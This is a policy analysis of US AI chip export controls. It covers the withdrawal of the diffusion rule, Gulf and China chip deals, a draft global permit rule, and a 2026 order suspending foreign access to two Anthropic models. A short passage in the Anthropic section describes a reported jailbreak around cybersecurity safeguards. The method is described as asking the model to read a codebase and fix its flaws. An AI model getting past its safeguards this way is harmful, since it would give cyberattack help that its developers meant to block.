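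The objection about surveillance is harder to answer. The US government would have known who rented computing power in Warsaw, possibly including Polish banks, hospitals and ministries, and its officials could have audited the building. BIS did not ask for the customers' data, and it allowed for laws that forbade disclosing their names. The Polish government would probably have had to agree to the arrangement. Still, customers could avoid it only by going elsewhere, and Poland got no right to inspect data centers in the United States. Inspectors from both countries, or an independent body, could have checked the same things with less cause for suspicion, but BIS offered neither.

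BIS never enforced the conditions, so the US government never found out how companies would have responded. The conditions were still in the regulations in August 2026, as CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* shows. In November, BIS removed the whole Data Center VEU framework, according to *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* by the investment newsletter writer Gayed (2026).

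## Why was the diffusion rule withdrawn?

BIS released the diffusion rule on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, and gave companies until May 15 to comply. That left Donald Trump's administration to decide whether to enforce the rule, and it dropped it. American chip sellers had campaigned against the rule before its release, and several governments had complained about how it treated them. The sellers' objections and the change of president probably mattered more than the complaints from abroad.

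### The campaign at home

Oracle, an American software and cloud company, attacked the rule before BIS published it. In *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons*, dated December 19, 2024, its executive vice president Ken Glueck (2024) called the rule a worse idea than the Clipper Chip, a failed 1990s plan for an encryption chip with built-in government access. He wrote that the rule guaranteed China most of the world's advanced AI business and could cost American companies their lead in cloud computing. On January 5, in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, Glueck (2025) predicted that it would be "one of the most destructive" ever to hit the American technology industry. Oracle had a direct interest because it rents out computing power around the world and would have been subject to the 25 and 7 percent limits.

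On the day the rule was released, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, Ned Finkle, called it a "200+ page regulatory morass, drafted in secret" (Fortune, 2025). Finkle also praised the first Trump administration, which Nvidia said had laid the foundation for American success in AI. Nvidia had little to gain from appealing to the outgoing Biden administration, which it, Microsoft and Oracle had already lobbied without success. Two days after the release, Fortune (2025) quoted Nvidia as looking forward to a return to Trump's policies. Nvidia was earning more from sales abroad than at home. The president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, John Neuffer, argued that the rule would cede strategic markets to competitors.

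Biden's commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, replied that the rule would build "a trusted technology ecosystem around the world" without stifling innovation, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia pushes back on Biden admin's 'misguided' AI order*.

The American AI industry was divided. In the same month, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, urged the incoming president in *The Wall Street Journal* to tighten chip controls. In April, Anthropic told the Commerce Department that the diffusion framework would help the United States keep its advantage in computing power, and asked for stronger measures against smuggling. Anthropic had its own commercial interest, because it buys computing power rather than selling chips and competes with Chinese developers.

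Supporters and opponents of the rule both said they wanted to stay ahead of China. In February, Glueck (2025) wrote in *America Last* that there was "no daylight" on this between the technology industry and the China hawks. But supporters thought the United States would keep its lead by limiting where chips went, while opponents thought it would do so by selling so widely that the rest of the world built on American technology.

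CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* raised a problem that neither side had stressed. The rule exempted published model weights, which gave developers in Tier 2 a reason to publish theirs and join an open-model community in which China was already the most prolific contributor. The rule was meant to keep countries within the American system, but it could have encouraged them to leave it gradually.

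### Complaints from other governments

The European Commission also responded on January 13, in the *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*. The two said they were concerned about the limits on selected member states, and called the EU an economic opportunity for the United States and "not a security risk". They had already raised this with the Biden administration and, like Nvidia, also addressed the incoming Trump administration, saying they looked forward to discussing the issue with it.

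The main complaint in Brussels was that the rule sorted EU countries into different tiers. Members of the European Parliament objected that this threatened the single market and the EU's common approach to AI, according to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025). They debated the matter on February 11, but under a procedure that did not lead to a vote on a resolution. The Polish Institute of International Affairs warned in *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* that the rule could set back Poland's plans for digitalization by 2035. It also expected leading companies from Tier 1 countries to build fewer data centers in Tier 2 countries.

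Outside the EU, India and Israel complained that they were not in the favored group, which also left out other major partners such as Switzerland, according to *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025).

These complaints were mostly about which tier countries were placed in. The Commission wanted all EU members to have the Tier 1 status that ten of them had, and India and Israel wanted to join the 18 countries in that tier. Unlike China, America's partners mostly did not object to the principle of applying American export law abroad. Washington could have resolved most of their complaints by adding countries to Tier 1.

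### The announcement of May 13

A week before the compliance date, the administration had signaled that it would repeal the rule but had reportedly not made a final decision. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy described competing factions inside the government and advised the administration to keep the tiers and repair them. They proposed adding Israel, Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, Iceland and all the remaining EU countries to Tier 1, raising India's ceiling, and removing the 7 percent limit on American cloud companies. They also proposed tightening the yearly allowance for small orders, cutting it from about 1,700 H100s to about 300 and then doubling it each year for three years.

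The administration abandoned the framework in 2025. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffery Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement staff not to enforce the rule and promised "a bold, inclusive strategy" for sharing American AI with trusted countries. BIS said it would issue a replacement, and it published its guidance on Huawei's chips the same day.

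BIS did not name the countries whose relations with Washington had suffered, but the law firm O'Melveny took it to mean countries in the Middle East, South Asia and Europe. Trump landed in Saudi Arabia that day on a tour of the Gulf, where governments badly wanted chips. BIS did not argue that the rule would have failed at one of its main purposes, keeping chips out of China.

### Eighteen months on the books

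In May 2025, BIS stopped enforcing the diffusion rule and said that it planned to remove it. Many accounts mistakenly say that the United States rescinded the rule that month. BIS's own headline encouraged the mistake, and Crowell & Moring used "rescinds" in the title of its alert. BIS also published two versions of its announcement, one stating that the Commerce Department had "announced" a rescission and the other that it had "initiated" one.

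In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the Congressional Review Act covered the press release. The Act requires agencies to send Congress each new rule before it can take effect. The Commerce Department replied in January 2026 that it had only begun rescinding the framework, which would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until the rescission was complete.

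In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), issued on May 12, GAO agreed that the planned rescission was not final. But it found that the order not to enforce the diffusion rule was itself a rule, because it changed the rights and duties of everyone the diffusion rule covered, and that the department should have sent the order to Congress. The department had weakened its case by telling GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace".

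GAO's finding had little practical force. Congress could have used it to vote down the decision not to enforce, but the president could have vetoed that vote. But the finding established that the diffusion rule had remained legally in effect for a year while the department acted as if it no longer existed.

The confusion also affected an older control that the administration supported and did not intend to relax. The diffusion rule had rearranged existing controls as well as adding new ones, and it had moved the 2023 license requirement for Chinese-owned companies outside China to a different part of the EAR (Holland & Knight, 2026). When BIS announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, exporters began asking whether the moved requirement was still in force. On May 31, 2026, more than a year later, BIS answered that it was, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. In the meantime,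 companies had to make their own judgments about the risk, according to Pillsbury, another law firm.

BIS tried to clear this up on February 26, 2026, by sending a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House office that reviews regulations, but it withdrew the rule on March 13. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) quotes the plan behind the rule, which was to rescind "portions" of the diffusion rule's changes and later issue a more streamlined framework. BIS never published that version.

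### What BIS removed and what it kept

The formal rescission took effect on November 19, 2026, as part of a rule that tightened the controls. Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) described the new rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive. Morrison Foerster also pointed to worldwide attention to the diversion of chips to China and to predictions of close scrutiny from Congress. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) did not mention the diffusion rule, but said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work. The new rule's summary ends with the rescission, noting that the diffusion rule "has never been enforced".

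The rescission ended the worldwide license requirement, the control on model weights and several license exceptions. It restored the country coverage of October 2023, under which exporters need licenses for three groups of listed countries. BIS then added Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries to the list.

BIS kept two parts of the diffusion rule: the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, and License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM), the exemption for chips passing through factories. ACM has probably become more useful, since servers are assembled in some of the countries that BIS has just added.

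Of the two, the worldwide scope matters more to other governments. Because this part of the diffusion rule remained in place after May 2025, a later administration could restore the worldwide license requirement without first extending American jurisdiction.

### How much did resistance abroad matter?

The rule's main duties never applied, so the episode tests only whether Washington could adopt a worldwide rule and keep it, not whether a Polish cloud company or the Indian government would have complied.

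There is some evidence that foreign resistance contributed to the rule's withdrawal. The Commission objected within hours, several partners complained, and BIS listed damaged relations among its reasons. Morrison Foerster also describes protests from American partners and allies, as well as from industry.

But the governments that complained took little further action. The countries best placed to hurt the United States were in Tier 1. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warned that if the United States restricted all its allies, Japan and the Netherlands might stop cooperating on controls over chipmaking machines, but the diffusion rule had given both nearly unrestricted access to American chips. It had also divided the EU, whose ten favored members had less reason to fight the rule. In August 2025, after the rule was withdrawn, the EU agreed to buy $40 billion of American AI chips and to adopt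 security standards against technology leaking to "destinations of concern", according to *EU to curb AI chip flows to China* (Bermingham, 2025). The EU made these commitments as part of a trade deal, and they hardly suggest that it had been ready to reject American conditions on chips.

The administration's other policies are also hard to reconcile with this explanation. In April 2025 it announced tariffs on nearly every trading partner, which angered far more governments than the diffusion rule had. In November 2026 it put new license requirements on five countries with which it had generally friendly relations. If it had mainly wanted to please Tier 2 countries, it could have moved the most important ones into Tier 1 and kept the rule for the others.

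The evidence is too thin to show that foreign resistance decided the matter. If resistance had been decisive, it would suggest that Gruber's go-it-alone power fails when a leader confronts most of the world at once. Foreign complaints did give the rule's American opponents a useful argument, and they made it easier for the administration to present a concession to industry as good diplomacy.

### How much did the cost to American sellers matter?

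The industry had been making two of BIS's three arguments since December. Before the announcement, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wrote that the main pressure on the administration came from American companies eager to open foreign markets.

The same companies had made the same arguments to the Biden administration and lost. Their expected costs were much the same in January and May 2025, so something else must explain why the Trump administration withdrew the rule. The Trump administration also acted against Nvidia's wishes in April 2025, when it restricted sales of the company's H20 chip to China.

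The administration seems to have accepted costs to sellers when the buyer was Chinese but found them much harder to justify when the buyer was in Poland or India. The November 2026 rule fits this pattern fairly well. It restricts sales to five countries but exempts companies with American headquarters, so the burden falls mainly on foreign operators and their suppliers. If this explanation is right, a leading country can impose rules on others as long as its own companies can tolerate them, and it will tend to write rules that favor those companies. Other governments then have reason to suspect that its security rules also serve commercial interests.

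### How much did the change of president matter?

The timing fits this explanation best. The outgoing Biden administration issued the rule with a first deadline four months into Trump's term, and the Trump administration blamed Biden by name when it dropped the rule. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy observed that bargaining country by country suited Trump's approach to trade better than published limits did.

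Trump kept Biden's chip controls of 2022 and 2023. He also kept the January 2025 rule that makes chip factories investigate their customers, which was as new as the diffusion rule and which BIS tightened in November 2026. That rule placed its duties on foundries and packagers and left Nvidia free to sell to most of the world. The change of president led BIS to reconsider the diffusion rule, but the industry's objections explain much of why that rule was the one withdrawn. Support for tough controls remained strong in Trump's own party. The November 2026 rule also removed the diffusion rule, and John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed it as a response to loopholes China had been "exploiting for years", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

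The late date also meant that almost nobody had invested in the rule. By May 2025 BIS had not approved a single data center company under it, and no government was known to have signed an agreement to double its ceiling. Drezner argues that governments find it hard to change arrangements in which domestic interests have invested, so the lack of investment made this rule easier to withdraw. If BIS had issued the same rule in 2023, an American cloud company that had invested in validation might have defended it against competitors that had not.

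On this explanation, a leader can impose worldwide rules quickly but cannot promise that they will last beyond the next election. No foreign government had to consent when BIS issued the rule or when the next administration dropped it. A company in Warsaw that began rebuilding its server halls in February 2025 to meet the security conditions would have wasted its money, and it would have good reason to wait the next time Washington sets a deadline that falls after an election.

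## What did Washington use in its place?

BIS promised a replacement when it dropped the diffusion rule, but it never issued one. By July 2025 the administration had not decided whether to write one, according to Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule*. A year later Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that the administration no longer intended to issue a replacement, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) reports. Most buyers in countries such as Poland and India therefore went back to needing no license. In the Gulf and China, where the older license requirements still applied, Washington set terms buyer by buyer.

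### The G42 model

Washington had tried this approach in 2023 and 2024 with the Emirati company G42. To get Nvidia chips, G42 gave up Huawei equipment and its Chinese investments, which included stakes in TikTok's parent, ByteDance, and the genetics company BGI (Fortune, 2024). G42's chairman and controlling shareholder, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, so a promise from the company was close to a promise from the state. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42. The Biden administration reportedly brokered the deal to keep China from gaining influence over the Gulf's technology sector (GZERO Media, 2024).

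The chips came last, when the Commerce Department approved their export in December 2024, about eight months after Microsoft announced its investment. The department gave the license to Microsoft for one of the company's own facilities, with extensive limits on who could have access.

One of G42's concessions, giving up its Chinese investments, was weaker than it seemed. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that a fund overseen by Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, took over the investments, so he still had a say in them. The diffusion rule's conditions covered a company's parents and sister firms, so they might have caught a transfer like this one.

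### The Gulf agreements

Trump visited Abu Dhabi two days after BIS announced it would not enforce the diffusion rule. There he agreed with the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, to build a large AI data center campus with G42 as a key partner, according to Firstpost's *US allows Microsoft to export Nvidia AI chip to UAE*. The two governments planned for the campus to reach 5 gigawatts, starting with 1. The UAE also promised matching investments in AI infrastructure in the United States.

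The agreement did not license any chips, and the Commerce Department's restrictions held up the project for months. The department approved the first licenses in September 2025, for Microsoft. The Associated Press' *Microsoft to send Nvidia's top AI chips to the UAE* (2025) reported that they covered more than 60,000 chips, under "stringent" safeguards and as part of a planned $15.2 billion investment. Microsoft's announcement gave the amount as the equivalent of 60,400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip with a TPP of about 5,000, which is about 19,000 H100-equivalents.

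In November 2025 the department authorized G42 and Humain, a Saudi AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. A GB300 scores roughly 60,000 TPP, so each company could buy

35,000 × 60,000 = 2,100,000,000 TPP

or about 133,000 H100-equivalents. The diffusion rule would have allowed ordinary licensees in the whole of the UAE about 50,000 through 2027, and a single National VEU about 100,000 at the end of 2025. The deals were therefore more generous than the rule they replaced, at least at first.

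The approvals were also less open. The department said that both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish them, and BIS was still discussing the requirements with the companies when it announced the approvals. BIS had published 19 paragraphs of such requirements for validated data centers.

The approvals were small enough to leave Washington with leverage. A data center needs about 2 kilowatts for each GB300-class chip, including the chip's share of servers and cooling, so 35,000 chips would use about 70 megawatts, or 7 percent of the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi. G42 would need further approvals to fill the rest, which gave it a reason to keep its promises.

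### A list of approved buyers

BIS turned the Emirati deal into regulation in July 2026. The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), moves the UAE into Country Group A:5, a group of close partners that can normally receive AI chips without a license. But BIS kept the license requirement for the UAE and exempted named buyers: Emirati government agencies, eight American companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, and two Emirati companies, G42 and Core42. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains that BIS relied on the diffusion rule's worldwide license requirement to justify keeping a requirement that the UAE's new status would have ended. The administration had previously called the diffusion rule a mistake.

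The exemption for the two Emirati companies lasts until April 6, 2027, unless they "become U.S. companies" by then. If they don't, they must apply to keep their status. Morgan Lewis notes that the rule does not define the phrase. It might mean moving a headquarters or selling a majority of shares to Americans. Either requirement would go well beyond the diffusion rule, which let a Tier 2 company keep its nationality if it accepted security conditions.

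BIS attributed the UAE's promotion partly to its protection of sensitive technology and partly to military cooperation. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites Emirati support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, and says the UAE had reaffirmed its promise of matching investments. BIS also said it would "favorably review" applications involving MGX, a state-backed Emirati investment firm. According to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), MGX had used a digital currency issued by a company linked to the Trump family for a $2 billion investment, and Senator Warren demanded that the commerce secretary testify. This does not prove that the investment led to the favorable treatment, but outsiders cannot check because BIS published no standard that MGX had met and others had not.

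Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to serve as the template for other Gulf and partner countries.

### The American AI exports program

The deals offered chips to buyers who already needed permission. In July 2025 Trump also ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program, which promotes "full-stack" packages that combine chips, cloud services, models and applications from several American companies. These packages must still comply with the export controls.

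Industry responded strongly. The department received 78 applications, three times its own estimate, while officials warned that they lacked the staff for their growing commercial work, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). In November 2026 the department chose 33 consortia, which get priority in export reviews, as Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's current name for AI.)

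Critics disagree about whether the program does too little or too much. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urge the administration to use it for economic statecraft instead of approving deals that industry would pursue anyway. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that the United States is moving toward a global licensing system centered on Washington, in which a country may need White House approval to train its own frontier models. The first criticism fits the program better, since the program adds no license requirement. The Fudan criticism is stronger when applied to the program and the license requirements together, because a government that can refuse chips can also make its preferred package the easiest one to buy.

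### H200s for China

Washington also made a deal over chip sales to China, the country its controls were meant to restrain. In December 2025, after a summit with President Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia, Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200 chip, with the US government taking a 25 percent cut.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 in total processing performance (TPP). Nvidia's H200, at 15,800, falls below that limit, but its newer Blackwell chips do not. The bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) lists the main conditions. The seller must show that the sale will not reduce the production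 capacity available to American customers, the Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. The rule also limits a company's shipments of each product to China to half the computing power it ships to American customers.

TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and the testing requirement brings them through the United States. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but because the chips enter the country, the administration could collect its 25 percent as an import tariff under Section 232, a law on imports that threaten national security. JD Supra, a legal news site, describes the tariff and the export rule together.

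Reexports of the same chips from third countries to China still faced a presumption of denial, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). A distributor in Singapore would normally be refused permission to sell an H200 to a Chinese company that Nvidia could supply from the United States. BIS can defend this difference because it can test and count chips that pass through an American laboratory. But the arrangement also protects the American government's 25 percent share, and it weakens the argument that third countries must accept strict conditions to keep every H200 out of China.

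Kessler pressed staff to approve the sales faster, according to three people quoted in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, according to House committee records described by EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). That is more than 17 times the number of H100s that the diffusion rule would have allowed most countries under ordinary licenses.

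Washington had approved far more chips than Beijing would let in. The chips are listed in the records as "Approved, not shipped", and Kessler told Congress in July that very few had gone. The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August, after Beijing granted its own import licenses, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). The United States reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of these chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, then stopped shipping them without explaining why, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

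### The draft global rule of early 2026

BIS tried to write its deals into a general rule but withdrew the draft in March 2026. The draft was the sixth version and ran to 129 pages, according to Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House* (2026). It would have required American permission for nearly every export of AI chips, to any country, according to Bloomberg's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026).

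Alper and Nellis, two Reuters reporters, saw a document that set out the conditions by the size of the installation:

| Chips | Conditions under consideration |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 | A license, unless the seller monitors the chips and the buyer runs software that stops them from joining a larger cluster |
| Up to 100,000 | Assurances from the buyer's government to the US government |
| Up to 200,000 | Possible visits by US export control officials |
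| 200,000 or more | Investment in American AI data centers, or security guarantees |

The draft dropped the diffusion rule's three groups and treated allies much like other countries. A German company that wanted 100,000 H100s would have needed assurances from the German government, whereas under the diffusion rule it needed only a signed certificate. The Warsaw company would have needed the same assurances from its own government, but it would not have shared a national ceiling with other Polish buyers. The draft did not cover model weights.

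The software condition for small orders was new. The diffusion rule had let small buyers get chips by signing a promise, which a shell company could easily do. Software that prevents chips from working together would make many small orders much less useful for training a large model, even if a smuggler collected the chips in one place. It would do little to stop someone from running finished models on separate machines, and a skilled buyer might find a way to remove it.

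The investment condition had a weaker link to security. Paying for a data center in Texas does not make it harder to smuggle chips out of one in Saudi Arabia. Saif Khan of the think tank IFP, a national security official under Biden, told Reuters that the rule could help reduce diversion, but that its global reach raised concerns that the administration wanted leverage over allies rather than security. The Commerce Department did little to dispel that concern when it said it was discussing how to formalize its approach to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, both of which had agreed to invest in the United States.

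The White House objected too, for a different reason. One of its officials told Axios that the draft did not reflect what Trump had said about export controls, and an industry source called it "diffusion 2.0". After the withdrawal, Freifeld, also of Reuters, quoted an official as saying that the rule "was always a draft". A former official thought the withdrawal reflected disagreement within the administration. Axios offers another explanation, that Trump sees chip exports as a bargaining tool. If so, he would have little reason to publish fixed terms.

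### Deals and general rules compared

| | Diffusion rule | Deals |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Published quotas through 2027, which BIS abandoned after four months | Mostly unpublished terms, some with an expiry date |
| Staff time | Standard applications, but from every country | Months of talks with each buyer, often with senior officials |
| Leverage | The same offer to every company in a group | Terms fitted to the buyer |
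| Equal treatment | Equal ceilings within Tier 2, whatever a country's size | Depends on the buyer's money, connections and usefulness |
| What the buyer concedes | Security, customer checks, reports | Often the same, plus investment, payments or changes of ownership |

The main argument for deals is that they give Washington more leverage. In the earlier illustration, a country with a poor alternative to American chips would accept conditions with a burden of up to 8, and a country with a good alternative would accept up to 3. If Washington publishes one set of conditions for both, it can ask each for 3 and get 6 in total, or ask each for 8 and get only 8, because the second country would refuse. If it sets terms separately, it can ask the first for 8 and the second for 3, and get 11.

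That works only if Washington holds firm in each negotiation. If it bargains as an equal and splits the gains, it gets 4 from the first country and 1.5 from the second, or 5.5 in total, slightly less than the uniform rule would bring. Holding firm is harder without a published rule to cite, especially when a president wants to announce an agreement during a state visit and the buyer knows the date.

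Staff time constrains deals. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told Congress that enforcement officials had more cases than they could handle, and asked to increase their positions from 299 to 669, and those overseas from 25 to 65. Each deal takes work before the chips ship and afterwards, when someone has to check whether the buyer is keeping its promises. BIS expected its UAE rule to reduce license applications by about 50 a year, but the commerce secretary must decide on each new applicant in the UAE, in consultation with the secretary of state and the national security adviser. The diffusion rule would have created far more applications, though junior staff could have checked most of them against published standards.

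A deal can look safer to a buyer than a rule that the next administration may drop, because the buyer knows the people who made the deal. G42 has reason to doubt this, since its exemption expires and depends on an undefined condition. Governments outside the talks are worse off. Under the diffusion rule, Portugal could at least read the two criteria that had kept it out of Tier 1. Saudi Arabia's Humain got the same number of chips as G42 in November 2025, but the July 2026 rule gave it no exemption and does not include a way to earn one.

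The concessions Washington obtains have also become less related to security. G42 gave up Chinese equipment and investments, which reduced the risk of diversion. Since 2025 Washington has also obtained investment in the United States and a share of Nvidia's sales to China. At Kessler's hearing Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, criticized the use of export controls as trade leverage, according to Legis1. If buyers conclude that they can pay for an exemption from a security control, they will take Washington's next security argument less seriously.

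### Negotiation or imposition?

The UAE signed an agreement because American law already barred it from buying the chips freely. Whether that counts as negotiation depends largely on the starting point. Suppose a country values American chips at 10 and its best alternative at 2, and it accepts a deal whose terms lower the chips' value to 6. The country is 4 better off than it would be without a deal, but 4 worse off than in September 2023, when it could buy the chips without a license.

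Those who call it negotiation can point to what the UAE obtained. G42 got more chips than the diffusion rule would have allowed it in 2025. The Emirati government got easier access to military goods and an end to American restrictions on support for its drone programs. No published rule offered these terms, and Washington agreed to them because the UAE had money, a useful location and a military partnership to offer. China's case supports the negotiation view even more clearly, since Beijing turned away most of the chips on offer. Economic pressure also does not cancel consent in law. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids a treaty obtained by the threat or use of force, and the states that drafted it in 1969 declined to add economic pressure to those grounds.

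Those who call the deal an imposition can reply that Washington created the need for it, much as in Gruber's account of go-it-alone power. The UAE could bargain over the number of chips and the size of its investments, but not over whether it needed permission. Its leading AI company also has nine months to become a US company, which does not look like a bargain between equals.

Each description fits part of the arrangement. Washington imposed the license requirement, and a rich and useful government then negotiated better terms. Smaller buyers mostly get the requirement without the better terms. After July 2026, a cloud company in Dubai that was not on the list still needed a license for a single H100, although its country had joined a group whose other members did not need one. The company itself had not agreed to that arrangement, though its government had, and its competitors on the list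 could buy as many chips as they wanted.

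## What do the 2026 controls reach that earlier ones did not?

Until 2026, American controls on AI mostly covered the shipment or transfer of items such as chips and model weights. But someone in Paris who uses an American chatbot receives only text, and a laboratory in Beijing that rents chips in Malaysia never takes possession of them. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' use of one company's AI models. In November BIS restricted the rental of large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, in any country outside the United States.

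### The order to Anthropic

The June order took effect within hours. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the Commerce Department's is-informed letter, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter required a license before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the company's Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere. Fortune (2026) reported that the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The diffusion rule's control on model weights had exempted the permanent employees of American companies.

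Anthropic had no quick way to sort customers by citizenship. A payment card or an internet address may show where a customer is, but not whether a student in Boston is a German citizen. Anthropic therefore turned both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, according to Greenberg Traurig.

The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that keep Fable from helping with certain cybersecurity tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski give some idea of why this would worry officials. By Anthropic's account, an early version of its strongest model, working unaided, had turned up critical security flaws in all the leading operating systems and browsers.

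Anthropic complied but disputed the grounds. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, that this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. The company had an interest in describing the problem as small, but it also said officials had presented their evidence only orally, which leaves outsiders little to check its account against.

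Anthropic's broader objection is harder to dismiss. No developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so a government that recalled a model over one narrow jailbreak would have grounds to recall every new model. Officials could reply that a jailbreak matters more in a model that is unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, but that argument requires a standard for how much capability is too much, and the department had not published one. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process with clear rules.

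On June 26 the department let Anthropic release the models to specific trusted partners. Four days later, after a review, it lifted the restrictions (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and general access returned on July 1. Businesses and public bodies in allied countries had gone without the models for almost three weeks.

One letter to one company ended use of a hosted model in nearly every country the same evening. Chip controls work far more slowly, because old chips keep running and BIS has to rely on sellers, customs officers and audits. Farrell and Newman found no American institution that could cut other countries off from the internet, but export law now seems to let the US government cut them off from AI models that run on an American company's servers.

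The order also affected Americans much more than a chip control does. When BIS refuses a chip license for Kazakhstan, American customers keep their access, but under this order they lost the product too. That probably helps explain why the restriction ended so soon, and it would limit how often any administration could use the same method, at least until developers can sort their users by nationality.

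### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department's legal authority for the order is doubtful if the order covered ordinary use of the models. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS had long held that a company did not export software under the EAR by letting a foreigner use it over the internet from the company's own server in the United States, provided that the foreigner could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

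A Fable customer in Paris seems to fit that description. The model's weights stay on the server, and the customer gets back a recipe or a draft contract. On this view, the letter barred Anthropic from sending the weights to a foreign office or showing them to a foreign engineer, but it did not cover ordinary use, and the company shut down more than it had to.

Anthropic and the lawyers who wrote about the letter read it more broadly. Anthropic described it as an order to suspend all access by foreign nationals, and Mayer Brown wrote that the government had extended export controls to providing access to the models as well as to the models themselves. Greenberg Traurig called it the first known American use of export control powers of this kind. Just Security, a law and policy journal, also presented the controls as unprecedented in its introduction to *Legal Considerations Related to the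 Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Egan, 2026).

The government has two reasonable arguments for the wider reading. First, a model's answers can be controlled technology. If Fable writes working attack code for a user abroad, that code has crossed the border even if the weights stayed in the United States. Second, a control only on copying the weights does not cover the way nearly everyone uses the product. Hardly any customer wants a copy, and a hostile intelligence service that can use a model through an app gets much of what it would gain by stealing it.

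The department's argument about answers would justify controls on particular answers or users, but hardly on a French lawyer's contract. The practical argument is a good reason to change the law, but companies had planned around BIS's published opinions for years, and other companies can't tell from an unpublished letter to one company whether those opinions still hold. This uncertainty affects, for example, an engineering firm that lets foreign clients run simulations on its American servers.

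The restriction lasted 18 days, too short for a court to settle any of this. Other governments no longer face the diffusion rule's published control on model weights, but the department has shown that it can restrict a model without any published rule.

### The gap in the chip rules

In 2009, BIS issued an opinion that cloud rentals were not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed that opinion in 2014. The opinion mattered little until 2022. After that, a Chinese laboratory that could not import H100s could still rent thousands of them in Malaysia.

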